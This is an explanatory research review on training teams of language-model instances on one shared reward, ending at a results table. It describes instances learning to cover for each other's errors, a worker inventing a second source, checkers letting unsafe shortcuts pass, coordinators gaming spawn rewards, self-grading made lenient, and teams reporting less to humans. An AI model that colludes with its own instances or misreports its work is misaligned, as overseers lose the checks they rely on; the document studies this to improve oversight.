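# Joint outcome training and collusion between a model's own instances

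## How instances of one model are trained on a shared result

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it is currently processing. A developer can run many copies of the same weights at once, each with its own context, and each running copy is called an instance. Over roughly the past two years, developers have increasingly had instances work in teams, where one divides up a task, others carry out the parts, and sometimes another reviews the work.

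Developers also train these teams, mostly by reinforcement learning. The team attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In joint outcome training, several roles learn together from one score for the team's final result. This is appealing because checking a final answer against a known one is easy, whereas working out how much each helper contributed is hard. But instances that share a score may learn to let each other's errors and unsafe actions pass, while the people running the team count on some of those instances to catch them. Whether that happens depends on what the training reinforces.

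### One set of weights in several roles

The coordinator is the instance that splits a task, hands out the parts and assembles the answer. Papers also call it the planner, orchestrator, main agent or CEO. A worker is an instance that carries out a part, and some papers call it a subagent or specialist. A checker is any instance or model assigned to judge another's work, and a monitor is a checker outside the team it judges.

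One model can fill all of these roles. In *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one 14-billion-parameter model as both coordinator and worker, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. The coordinator's prompt describes a tool that takes a subtask and returns a result. That tool is another instance of the same model, with access to web search. Sharing one model saves hardware, and giving the worker its own context keeps long, messy search results out of the coordinator's.

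*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by organising instances like a small company. A CEO instance hires up to eight specialists, writes a job description for each and talks with them over a message board. All of them run on the same weights, so the specialisation exists only in their contexts. A "Data Engineer", for example, is the model plus text that gives it that job.

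An instance can be a checker without being labeled one in its prompt. In the two-role team of Mo and colleagues, for example, only the coordinator is in a position to notice a bad report from the worker.

### From the task to the update

Suppose the task is to find out which university the architect of a certain city's tallest tower attended. The coordinator sends a worker the subtask of finding out who designed the tower. The worker searches, opens one page, finds a name and falsely reports it as "confirmed on two independent sites". The coordinator accepts the report, sends out a second subtask about the architect's education, and gives the university it gets back as the final answer. One such attempt, including all the workers' searches, is a rollout.

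The outcome grader then turns the team's final result into a reward, for example by running unit tests on a program or comparing an answer with a reference. Mo and colleagues had another language model compare the coordinator's answer with the reference, and correctness made up 90% of the reward. The rest depended on well-formed tool calls and does not matter here. The coordinator happens to name the right university, so the reward is 1, even though nobody graded the claim about two sites.

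A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy. The algorithm therefore has the team attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. The standard method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, computes an advantage for each rollout:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are of the rewards from all rollouts of the same task. Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude has a stronger effect.

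If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Mo and colleagues then copy the coordinator's advantage to all the worker rollouts beneath it. The worker's sentence about the two sites gets +1, the same as the search that found the right name. The formula doesn't distinguish a misleading report from the good work around it, so the update reinforces both.

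The update trains the model only on tokens it wrote. Search results and messages from teammates serve as context but are not trained on directly. The update therefore reinforces the false sentence in the worker's context and the decision to accept it in the coordinator's context, and both changes affect the same weights.

Joint training does not teach everything that winning teams do, though. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, use the same formula with eight team attempts per problem, and they point out that behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out. In the example with four rollouts, if the worker invents a second source in all of them, the pushes add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If it does so in both successes and one of the failures, the sum is +1 and the habit grows. If it does so in one success and both failures, the sum is −1 and the habit weakens. These sums are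 approximate, because real updates also depend on how likely each token already was.

With only four rollouts, a coincidence can easily produce that +1. Over thousands of tasks, coincidences should mostly cancel out, leaving whatever tends to go with reward. A lasting habit of staying silent about a partner's errors can therefore form only if silence goes with success on average, which requires that it sometimes increase the reward.

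The formula also gives more weight to the rarer outcome when successes and failures are uneven. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Zarov and colleagues, who use groups of 16, drop such groups. So a team that always gets the answer right learns nothing from that task about honest reporting, no matter how often its workers invent sources.

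In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues informally, without proving it, that when one final reward is spread evenly over the many decisions in a long rollout, the signal for any single decision becomes difficult to tell from noise. Training may therefore be slow to punish one misleading line among a thousand steps, and equally slow to encourage it.

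### Who gets updated, and on what reward

The arrangement in the example trains all roles on one reward. Zarov and colleagues do the same with their organisation, and *WideSeek-R1* (2026) does it with a lead agent and its subagents, giving every agent and every token in a rollout the same advantage. The stated reason is that more complex schemes for dividing credit may lead to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the developer wanted.

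Developers can instead train all roles with separate credit, so that each instance's reward depends on its own part. Credit assignment is the rule that decides how much of a team's reward each instance's actions receive. As a comparison, Jha and colleagues let agents keep the same messaging tools but rewarded each only for its own success, which created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. Papers are also easy to misread on how they assign credit. Zhang's survey describes the system of Mo and colleagues as using role-specific advantages, but Mo and colleagues write that their implementation passes the coordinator's advantage unchanged to the workers.

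The remaining option is to freeze one role's weights while its partner trains. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 froze the workers and trained only the coordinator, citing instability and ambiguous credit. Zhang calls this the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice. The drawback is that the frozen component does not improve.

If the coordinator and worker share weights, training either role changes the network used for both. This is true even when each role has its own reward, which only determines how that role's tokens affect the update. Leaving a role's tokens out of the update does not freeze that role, because training on the other role's tokens still changes the shared weights. To freeze it, the developer has to keep an older copy of the weights for it, and from then on the two roles run on different models.

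A frozen component can also be a monitor. The monitor's verdict loses its value if it cooperates with the model it judges, so the two are kept apart and the monitor is tested separately in designs from AI control (research on using models safely even when nobody can vouch for their motives). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) finds that many approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems not cooperating in this way.

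### What counts as collusion

Researchers define collusion differently, so they disagree about which cases count. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) stays close to everyday usage and defines it as secret collaboration between AI agents to get around the rules or goals that a system's designer set, whether the agents exchange messages or coordinate through observation and imitation. Secrecy is a fairly clear test, under which a monitor that hides an agent's mistake from the overseer is colluding, while a team that would tell any outsider what it is doing is cooperating. Secrecy is also the tactic a misbehaving system would most need while people can still switch it off.

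*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, whether or not it is secret. Part of the reasoning is that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems, and that the line between explicit and tacit agreement may break down for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours. Another reason is that textbook collusion involves parties who would normally compete, such as firms fixing prices, while AI agents may have complementary interests from the start. This applies especially to joint training, because instances that share one reward have no rivalry to overcome.

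*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) attempts a more formal definition. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the usual concept has three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott et al. keep only the last, since the harm is the same whether or not anyone hid or intended anything. That seems right about the harm, but someone still has to decide who the victim is. For example, a monitor and a human who together catch a misbehaving agent gain at its expense, but nobody would call that collusion.

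The secrecy test for collusion would not easily cover OpenAI's agents that found each other in 2026, which coordinated in ways nobody had asked for but seldom seemed to be trying to hide it from people. It also fits trained habits badly, because a network that has learned not to mention certain errors has made no agreement with anyone. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* offers a definition closer to a checker's job, in which collusion is an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents.

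For jointly trained teams, the most useful definition combines parts of several of these definitions. Collusion is coordinated behaviour by instances that defeats a check or keeps something from the overseer. It doesn't require an explicit agreement, because training can coordinate the instances. Covering is a narrower act that researchers can look for in the logs. An instance covers for a partner when it ignores, accepts or does not report an error or unsafe action by the partner that the overseer would want to know about.

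### What looks like covering

A checker may let an error through because it is doing nothing, rather than because it is covering for another instance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied an existing system in which one role plans and monitors while the other does the reasoning. The two roles share weights and receive one final reward. The researchers hid a given turn from the model and measured how much its next output changed. Both roles mattered before training, but afterwards the reasoning role had much less influence and often just copied or summarised its partner or left its turn blank. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

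This is free-riding, and Zhang and colleagues trace part of it to the formula in the system they studied, which divides each rollout's signal by its number of turns. A turn in a two-turn success therefore gets twice the weight of a turn in a four-turn success. This favors short exchanges, and exchanges stay short when one partner is idle. Removing the division reduced free-riding but did not eliminate it.

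Covering for a partner requires an error to hide, but free-riding can happen without one. The two can still look identical in the logs, because a checker that approves everything unread also approves its partner's errors. Cross-play, or testing an agent with a partner it was not trained with, can help distinguish them, because a free-riding checker should also miss a new partner's errors.

A checker can miss errors made by another instance of the same model because both had the same training. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that two agents on one underlying model may make the same errors even when their contexts are separate. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found this effect in cases where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 clicked on the wrong spot in a screenshot. A second call of the same model caught 17% of these misses, while a cheaper, different model caught 61%, though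 it also flagged more items overall. The sample is small and the task is visual, so the exact figures may not carry over to reviewing code or research.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a milder version of this in reviews of code and documents with planted errors. The findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Song could not separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one, and none of the same-model records include the model's raw output, so this is supporting evidence at best. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise, so switching models may also become less helpful over time.

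Sharing weights does not by itself make a checker lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh context or in the conversation where the action had just taken place. The models were often more lenient in the ongoing conversation, and in one setting they were five times more likely to approve an unsafe code patch. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. The leniency depended on how the conversation was laid out, so a checker with its own context avoids this source of bias.

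Mo and colleagues saw their coordinator notice problems in a worker's report, object, and then give way. They suspect it gave way because the report arrived in the format of a user's message, which the model tends to go along with. This looks a lot like covering for the worker, but the likely cause is how the report was formatted.

### Three criteria

If joint outcome training teaches covering, covering should rise during training. Blind spots and deference to users can exist before training starts, so a single test of the finished team proves little. The evidence has to include tests of the starting model and, preferably, of several checkpoints during training. Even a rise is not enough to show that the training teaches covering, because free-riding can also increase during training.

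If the shared reward leads a checker to cover for a worker, the checker should also do so less when the worker is frozen or rewarded separately. Testing this requires a second training run that is as similar as possible except for the worker. If the checker becomes just as lenient with a frozen worker, the shared reward is probably not the cause. The comparison is less clean when the roles share weights, because separate rewards still change the one network that plays every role.

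An experiment on collusion should test whether the checker reports faults that the outcome grader misses. If the unit tests catch a bug, the whole team loses its reward, so training encourages the checker to report bugs. But the team keeps its reward if it takes an unsafe shortcut that still passes the tests, or invents a second source for a correct answer. A team can therefore get better at catching bugs while it gets worse at reporting shortcuts, and an experiment that counts only bugs would miss the change.

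## When a shared reward makes silence pay

In an invented example, a checker reads a worker's program shortly before a deadline and finds a fault. The outcome grader is a set of unit tests that catches this fault with probability g. If the checker says nothing, the team gets its reward of 1 whenever the tests miss the fault, so silence earns 1 − g on average. If the checker reports the fault, the worker has a 60% chance of repairing the program in time, so reporting earns 0.6 on average. Silence therefore earns more than reporting when g is below 0.4.

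Silence gets a higher reward than reporting only when g is below 0.4. It gets 0.9 for a kind of fault that the tests catch one time in ten, so training favors silence, but only 0.1 for a kind they catch nine times in ten, so training favors reporting. The checker therefore learns to report mainly the faults that the grader would probably have caught anyway.

The threshold depends on how easy the repair is. If the chance of a timely repair is r, silence has a higher expected reward than reporting when g is below 1 − r. With plenty of time, r is close to 1 and silence gains almost nothing. If a report ends the task, silence has the higher expected reward for any fault the grader might miss. The example also assumes that the checker can tell the two kinds of fault apart. If it can't, training responds to the average g over all the faults it finds, and the checker may learn to report everything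 or nothing.

Real graders miss a lot. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks built from real security holes, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents' programs passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but no agent passed both the functional and the security tests on more than 25.1%. Roughly two-thirds or more of each agent's working programs were therefore insecure, and a grader that ran only the functional tests would have given them full reward. Similarly, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that in ordinary software work, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025.

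The incentive is even more direct when the checker's verdict is the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that when one network both writes and grades answers, training can raise the reward just by making the grading more lenient, until the network approves almost everything.

### The reporting game

In the example, one checker decides alone. In a team, several instances may notice the same fault, and if they share weights, training changes all of them at once. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, work out how this affects reporting.

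Their game has a set of agents and a set of tasks. Each task has a benefit and one or more witnesses, the agents who can stop it. Each agent makes a single choice, to report or to stay silent, and a report stops every task the agent witnesses. A task completes only if all its witnesses stay silent, and the team then collects the benefit whether or not the task was safe. In terms of the earlier example, g and r are both zero, so the grader catches nothing and a report leaves no chance of a repair.

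An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. The fines come out of the team's reward, and a silent agent that is audited is fined even if another witness reported the task. An agent's deterrence is its expected penalty for silence, which is its fine times its chance of being audited, plus any fixed penalty that applies whether or not it is audited. The team learns to stay silent before the audits begin, then continues training with them in place. This order is plausible because a developer may tighten oversight only after something has gone wrong.

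The case closest to instances of one model is the one where all agents share a policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action. Each agent stays silent with probability p and makes its own random draw. If every task has k witnesses, it completes with probability p^k, because all k have to stay silent. With B for the total benefit of the tasks and D for the total deterrence of the agents, the team's expected reward is

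J(p) = B·p^k − D·p

Complete silence (p = 1) earns B − D and complete reporting (p = 0) earns 0. Once D exceeds B, complete reporting earns the team more than complete silence, and more than any mixture of the two, because p^k is never larger than p. An auditor who compared only the two extremes would set D a little above B and expect the team to start reporting.

Gradient-based training doesn't compare the extremes, however. It moves p a little in whichever direction raises the reward from where the team is now. The slope of the reward is

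J′(p) = k·B·p^(k−1) − D

and at complete silence this equals kB − D. As long as D is below kB the slope there is positive, so a small step toward reporting lowers the reward and training reverses it. Silence is then a local maximum, a point better than everything near it, even though complete reporting earns more.

Take one task with a benefit of 1, four witnesses and a total deterrence of 1.5. D lies between B = 1 and kB = 4, and the rewards look like this:

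| Each agent's chance of silence (p) | Chance that the task completes (p⁴) | Expected cost of silence (1.5p) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that starts at silence has to pass through −0.81 to reach 0. The lowest point, where the slope is zero, divides the starting positions:

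p* = (D / kB)^(1/(k−1)) = (1.5 / 4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

From below 0.72 training leads to reporting, and from above it leads back to silence.

Each of the four witnesses has a deterrence of 0.375. If the other three stay silent, one report loses the team the whole benefit of 1 and saves 0.375, a net loss of 0.625. Three further reports would lose nothing more, because the task has already stopped, and each would save another 0.375. Four reports together therefore leave the team 0.5 better off, but a small change in a shared policy almost never produces all four. If each witness reports 1% of the time, a lone report occurs about once in 26 episodes and all four occur together once in 100 million.

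In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players share a policy. If no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by acting differently, however large the change. Their proof uses the same observation, that when a slight shift in a shared policy changes any player's action, it nearly always changes only one player's. A developer who kept training just one member of such a team would gain nothing, because at least two members have to change together to raise the payoff.

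The team has no plan to stay silent, so an overseer who read all its communications would not find one. The silence is still collusion in the sense defined earlier.

Adding witnesses makes it harder for training to move the agents away from silence. With eight witnesses, silence stays a local maximum until D reaches eight times the benefit, even though eight agents that had learned to report would be more likely than four to stop an unsafe task.

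The trap also depends on what triggers the fine. Casheekar and Tangirala compare two rules for a single task with two witnesses, a benefit of 1 and fines that total 1.5 if both stay silent. If p is each witness's probability of staying silent, fining silence itself gives J(p) = p² − 1.5p, and training from any p above 0.75 leads back to silence. Imposing the same total fine only if the unsafe task is completed gives J(p) = −0.5p², and training from any p below 1 leads to reporting. Under the second rule, a witness that stays silent isn't fined if the other reports, so one report cancels the whole team's fine. Nobody has shown that this still works with many tasks or with other penalties for silence, but it looks easy to try.

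### Where to place the audits

An auditor can remove the trap by raising the deterrence, D, above kB. In the example, D must be more than 4, or more than 1 for each witness, and at that level even a lone report brings a net gain. Much less deterrence can be enough if the witnesses don't all share one policy.

Suppose each of the four agents has its own deterrence level, and the auditor raises one agent's level slightly above 1. The team now earns more when that agent reports, whatever the others do, so the agent learns to report. Its reports stop the task, so the other three no longer gain anything by staying silent, and even a very small deterrence is enough to make them report too. The total deterrence needed is a little over 1 instead of 4.

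The audit condition of Casheekar and Tangirala repeats this step for a whole team:

1. Look for a group of agents with a common policy whose combined deterrence exceeds the benefit of the tasks it witnesses, counting each task once for every witness in the group.
2. Remove that group, along with all its tasks.
3. Repeat with the groups and tasks that remain.

If the procedure removes every group, exact gradient updates lead to complete reporting as long as every agent starts with some chance of reporting. If it stops with groups left, those groups stay silent whenever they start close enough to silence, except in borderline cases where deterrence exactly equals benefit.

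A task adds to the total the auditor must cover only through the first removed group that contains one of its witnesses. The auditor has to cover the benefit once for each witness in that group, so four times if there are four. Putting co-witnesses, the agents that witness the same task, in separate groups therefore lowers the total needed to meet the condition. In one balanced family of games, the total for a fully shared policy is exactly k times the total when each role has a separate policy.

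Whether the team learns to report depends on how the auditor divides the audit total among the witnesses, as well as on its size. If the auditor splits the example's 1.5 evenly, which seems like the natural way to run random audits, each witness has 0.375. That is less than the benefit of 1, so all four stay silent, even with four separate policies. If one witness has 1.2 and the others have 0.1 each, all four learn to report.

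### What small networks learned

The proof assumes exact gradients, but real training has to estimate them from samples. To test how much of the result holds under those conditions, Casheekar and Tangirala trained networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks are tiny, with a single layer of 32 hidden units, and each episode lasts one step, in which all agents act simultaneously. The main experiments have 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task, and use 24 witness graphs (patterns of which agents witness which tasks). Half of the situations are unsafe and half are legitimate. The agents aren't told which is which and have to learn from the reward when to report.

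Each run begins by training a shared network without audits. The network starts with a silence probability of 0.75 and ends up reporting little more than once in 100,000 decisions. This preliminary stage is the study's clearest evidence that a shared reward can teach silence about unsafe work, but the result depends on the starting probability. Silence incurs a small fixed penalty even without audits, so the formula above still gives a dividing point, and a network that started well below it would have learned to report everything.

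Then the audits begin. In the main comparison, the agents in "witness groups" share networks in such a way that no two co-witnesses have the same one. "Shuffled groups" have the same sizes and the same audits, but with the agents assigned at random. Full recovery means that the team completes under 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. With the same audit budget throughout, the results were:

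| Who shares a network, and how audits fall | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries, of 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Witness groups, audits designed for them | 51.20% | 9 |
| Shuffled groups, same audits | 84.79% | 0 |
| Witness groups, equal audits for everyone | 99.95% | 0 |
| One network for all, plus an identity input for each agent | 88.93% | 0 |
| One network for all, independent draws | 99.99% | 0 |
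| One network for all, a single common draw | under 0.01% | 48 |

Separating co-witnesses lowered unsafe completion by 33.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 21.03 to 45.13 across graphs. Despite this large effect, most teams still did not recover, and eight of the nine full recoveries came from one family of graphs, in which agents are arranged in a ring and witness tasks near them. The comparison also somewhat favors witness groups, because the audits were designed for them. When shuffled groups received audits designed for them instead, the advantage shrank to 26.03 points. When both groups also had twice the budget, it fell to 4.78 points, with an interval that includes zero.

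The evidence on where to place audits is stronger. On 24 further graphs, with the groups held fixed and equal spending, audits built from the condition left 57.41% of unsafe tasks completed, compared with 99.62% for audits designed to make silence as unprofitable as possible for every potential coalition. An auditor who considered only which outcome earns the most reward would have chosen the second kind, which had almost no effect.

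Meeting the condition usually wasn't enough, though. In the first set of experiments, 78 runs at the standard budget met it in every unsafe situation, but only 10 of them recovered. None of the 162 runs that failed to meet it recovered. One reason is that the teams rarely report at the start of training. A typical batch of 512 episodes has about an 82% chance of containing no report in an unsafe situation, and training can't reinforce an action that never occurs. Training four times as long on a subset of graphs raised full recoveries under witness groups from 8 to 14 of 24.

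However, more frequent reports are not enough for a fully shared network to recover. When Casheekar and Tangirala reset that network to a silence probability of 0.95, reports were common but the team was still above the dividing point, and it returned to silence in all 72 runs. Resetting it to 0.75 often produced the opposite failure. With eight witnesses per task, the agents ended up reporting everything, including legitimate tasks, in 32 of 36 runs. A much larger budget helped more, with the fully shared network recovering in 35 of 48 runs at eight times the standard budget.

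### Do instances of a language model draw independently?

The most striking contrast in the table is between 0 and 48 recoveries for the same shared network. With a common draw, one random number decides for all agents, so they all report or all stay silent. A task then completes with probability p instead of p^k, and the expected reward becomes (B − D)·p. This is linear in p, so whenever D exceeds B, more reporting always raises the expected reward. Because no agent ever reports alone, training does not have to get past a stage where only one agent reports.

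The formula may not fully explain the result. A common draw also leaves only two joint actions to explore, and in this setup it multiplies the raw learning signal by about the number of agents. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Even so, the game's predictions for instances of a language model depend heavily on whether they behave more like independent draws or a common one.

Each instance samples its tokens independently, so two instances with identical contexts can give different answers, but their behaviour is still strongly correlated. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer each player's convention for giving hints. They then measured how often three copies of a model all misread the same player. On players for whom the transcript contained evidence, three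 copies of GPT-5.4-mini were as good a safeguard as 1.64 independent observers, while three copies of the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only 1.11. The study measured misreadings rather than decisions about whether to report, but its results suggest that four instances watching one worker provide far fewer than four independent chances to notice a fault.

This differs from a common draw, which requires that whenever one witness reports, the others do too. In Beaumaster and Schrater's account, some players are hard for every copy to read, but given the player, each copy still errs independently. In the reporting game, this would be a silence probability near 1 in some situations and near 0 in others. Four agents that each stay silent 99% of the time agree in about 96% of episodes, but they are still deep in the trap, because when a report does come, it comes alone.

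For language models, something that all the witnesses read before deciding could have this effect, such as a message from the coordinator on whether the team will report this time. This is a guess, because the game doesn't include messages. It would also be risky, since one bad message could silence everyone. Without such a signal, it seems better to assume that instances of one model draw independently, which is also the pessimistic assumption.

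Giving each role a different prompt may not help much either. The closest comparison in the experiments is the shared network with an identity input for each agent. It can in principle learn a separate silence probability for each agent, but it never fully recovered at the standard budget. The comparison is loose, because a system prompt can change a language model's behaviour far more than an untrained identity input changes a small network's.

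The networks in the game also learn only from the reward. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about bugs, fraud and whistleblowing, and may readily report some kinds of fault before joint training starts. If so, it may start on the reporting side of the dividing point, and audits in place from the first day would push it further toward reporting. The same audits might fail if they began after the model had learned to stay silent. A language model may also carry a habit of reporting from one kind of task to another, which the networks have no chance to do because they face the same eight situations repeatedly.

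The game is harsher or simpler than real work in several ways. A report stops everything its author witnesses, every situation is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and the auditor knows which is which and can prove that an agent stayed silent. In real work, a report can lead to a repair, as in the invented example, and that weakens the reason to stay silent. But real auditors often can't tell that there was anything to report. Two instances that review each other's work have much the same incentive to let faults pass. There are also signs of declining reports in language models. As Zarov and colleagues trained their company-like team of instances on a shared reward, it reported to humans less often in two of three tests, though they did not isolate the cause.

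## Training the coordinator alone or training every role

If a shared reward teaches workers to mislead or coordinators to overlook misleading reports, freezing the workers and training only the coordinator should remove at least part of the effect. Developers have trained teams this way and with every role learning, but they chose for practical reasons and mostly measured accuracy. A November 2026 study also counted misleading reports under each arrangement, starting every run from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

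### Frozen workers in Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It can run as an "agent swarm", in which a coordinator creates workers as needed and runs them in parallel. According to Kimi's launch announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 workers and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps.

According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the coordinator and ran the workers on fixed checkpoints saved partway through training. To save computing power, it trained the coordinator with small workers first and larger ones later.

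The training treats a worker's report like a web page that the coordinator has looked up. Suppose again that a worker falsely reports an architect's name as "confirmed on two independent sites", and that the coordinator accepts this and reaches the right answer. The update still reinforces the coordinator's decision to accept the report, but it no longer reinforces the false sentence, because it leaves out everything the worker wrote. A frozen worker therefore can't learn to exaggerate, but the coordinator can still learn to accept exaggerations, and perhaps to phrase subtasks in ways that draw out confident reports.

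Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the workers, both unrelated to safety. Credit is hard to assign, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each worker did. Training the roles together can also be unstable.

The coordinator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first term rewards the coordinator for creating workers, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. But a coordinator can earn that reward by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot shrinks λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which leaves only the final result. The need for r_finish shows that a coordinator can learn to game its reward even when it is the only role being trained.

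The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, while a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. We can't tell from this comparison between a team and one agent whether training the workers as well would have helped or hurt.

### Teams that train every role

*WideSeek-R1* gives every agent the team's advantage, as do Mo and colleagues. *WideSeek-R1* then averages over the agents in a rollout, so in a team of one coordinator and ten workers, each agent has one-eleventh of the weight. Without this step, rollouts with many workers would dominate the update, and the coordinator could keep adding workers without improving the answer. The averaging doesn't separate good workers from unreliable ones, which *WideSeek-R1* lists as a limitation, since the reward can't distinguish a bad plan from a badly executed subtask.

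In Mo and colleagues' system, the coordinator reads a summary that the worker writes at the end of its search. Using summaries improved accuracy, partly because the worker's raw output could distract the coordinator or end in an unfinished tool call. But it also leaves the coordinator with less to check a report against. In the architect example, the coordinator would not see that the worker had opened only one page.

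Both systems learned successfully, so joint training isn't always unstable. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, the team of agents kept improving after step 120, while a single agent trained with the same method got worse on two of three benchmarks. But their models have only 4 and 14 billion parameters, against about a trillion for Kimi K2.5, and the teams are far smaller. *WideSeek-R1* also forbids workers from creating workers of their own, because allowing it severely destabilised training. Moonshot's concern about instability seems reasonable for a swarm of 100.

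*WideSeek-R1* provides some evidence on whether the workers need training. The researchers put either the trained model or the original one in each role and measured item F1, which combines the share of entries in the team's table that are correct with the share of required entries the team found. The original model scored 31.2% in both roles. The score rose to 34.7% with the trained model only as coordinator, 34.2% with it only as the workers, and 40.0% with it in both roles. The researchers conclude that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance.

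The test supports a weaker conclusion, because the researchers swapped finished models and never trained a coordinator with frozen workers. Such a coordinator could have adapted to its workers and might have scored well above 34.7%. The results do suggest that the trained roles suit each other. The separate gains of 3.5 and 3.0 points add up to 6.5, but together the trained roles gained 8.8. Some of the extra 2.3 points may come from habits the roles learned together, or a good plan may help more when competent workers carry it out.

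Developers can also freeze the coordinator and train the workers. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search agents that earn a reward when a frozen main agent answers correctly using the documents they found. Here the worker, rather than the coordinator, can adapt to its partner's weaknesses. It earns no reward for leading the main agent to a wrong answer, but it could learn to overstate the evidence if that makes the main agent more likely to accept the correct answer.

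### How LEAD-RL assigns credit

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEAD-RL, a method meant to train the workers without rewarding them for bad reports. It uses one set of weights for the coordinator, the workers and two kinds of verifier. A local verifier checks each worker's report before the coordinator sees it, and a global verifier checks the final answer. Neither verifier has access to the reference answer.

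The team attempts each question four times and earns a reward only for a correct final answer. The coordinator receives the usual advantage. For the workers, a model from outside the team, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first judges each report. It sees the question, the reference answer, the subtask, the report and excerpts from what the worker's tools returned, but not the team's final answer or whether it was correct. It then assigns one of three labels:

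- *Helpful* means that the report gives accurate, supported information that advances the research, such as good evidence against a plausible wrong answer.
- *Harmful* means that the report makes a confident and seriously misleading claim.
- *Neutral* covers everything else, including failed searches, unsupported guesses and any judgment in which the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

The label determines how much of the team's advantage A the worker inherits. A helpful report gets max(A, 0), a neutral report gets A, and a harmful report gets min(A, 0). If two of the four attempts succeed, A is about +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures, and the gate works like this:

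| Label of the report | Worker's advantage when the team succeeds | Worker's advantage when the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The training then scales down the workers' advantages. The workers' share starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2, and the method divides it among the workers in the rollout whose advantage isn't zero. With five such workers, each one's advantage initially counts for 8% as much as the coordinator's.

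The gate stops a harmful report from inheriting a positive advantage, but it doesn't punish the report when the team succeeds. It also doesn't change the coordinator's advantage, so the coordinator can still learn to let harmful reports pass, as it can with freezing.

The judge may also miss the reports that matter most for covering. The rubric defines a harmful claim as one that pushes the investigation toward a wrong answer. It lists fabricated evidence as an example, but the worker in the architect example invents a second source for a correct name. A judge could fairly call that report harmful because the source is invented, or helpful because the name is right. If the judge calls it helpful, the false sentence passes both the outcome grader and the gate.

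### Four versions of one team

Wu and colleagues started with Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, and trained it on example transcripts. From this supervised checkpoint they made three reinforcement learning runs with the same questions and tools. One trained only the coordinator and kept the workers fixed, one trained both roles with the team's advantage, and one used the gate. On BrowseComp, the four versions compare as follows:

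| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 |
| Coordinator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 |
| Both roles, gated credit | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 |

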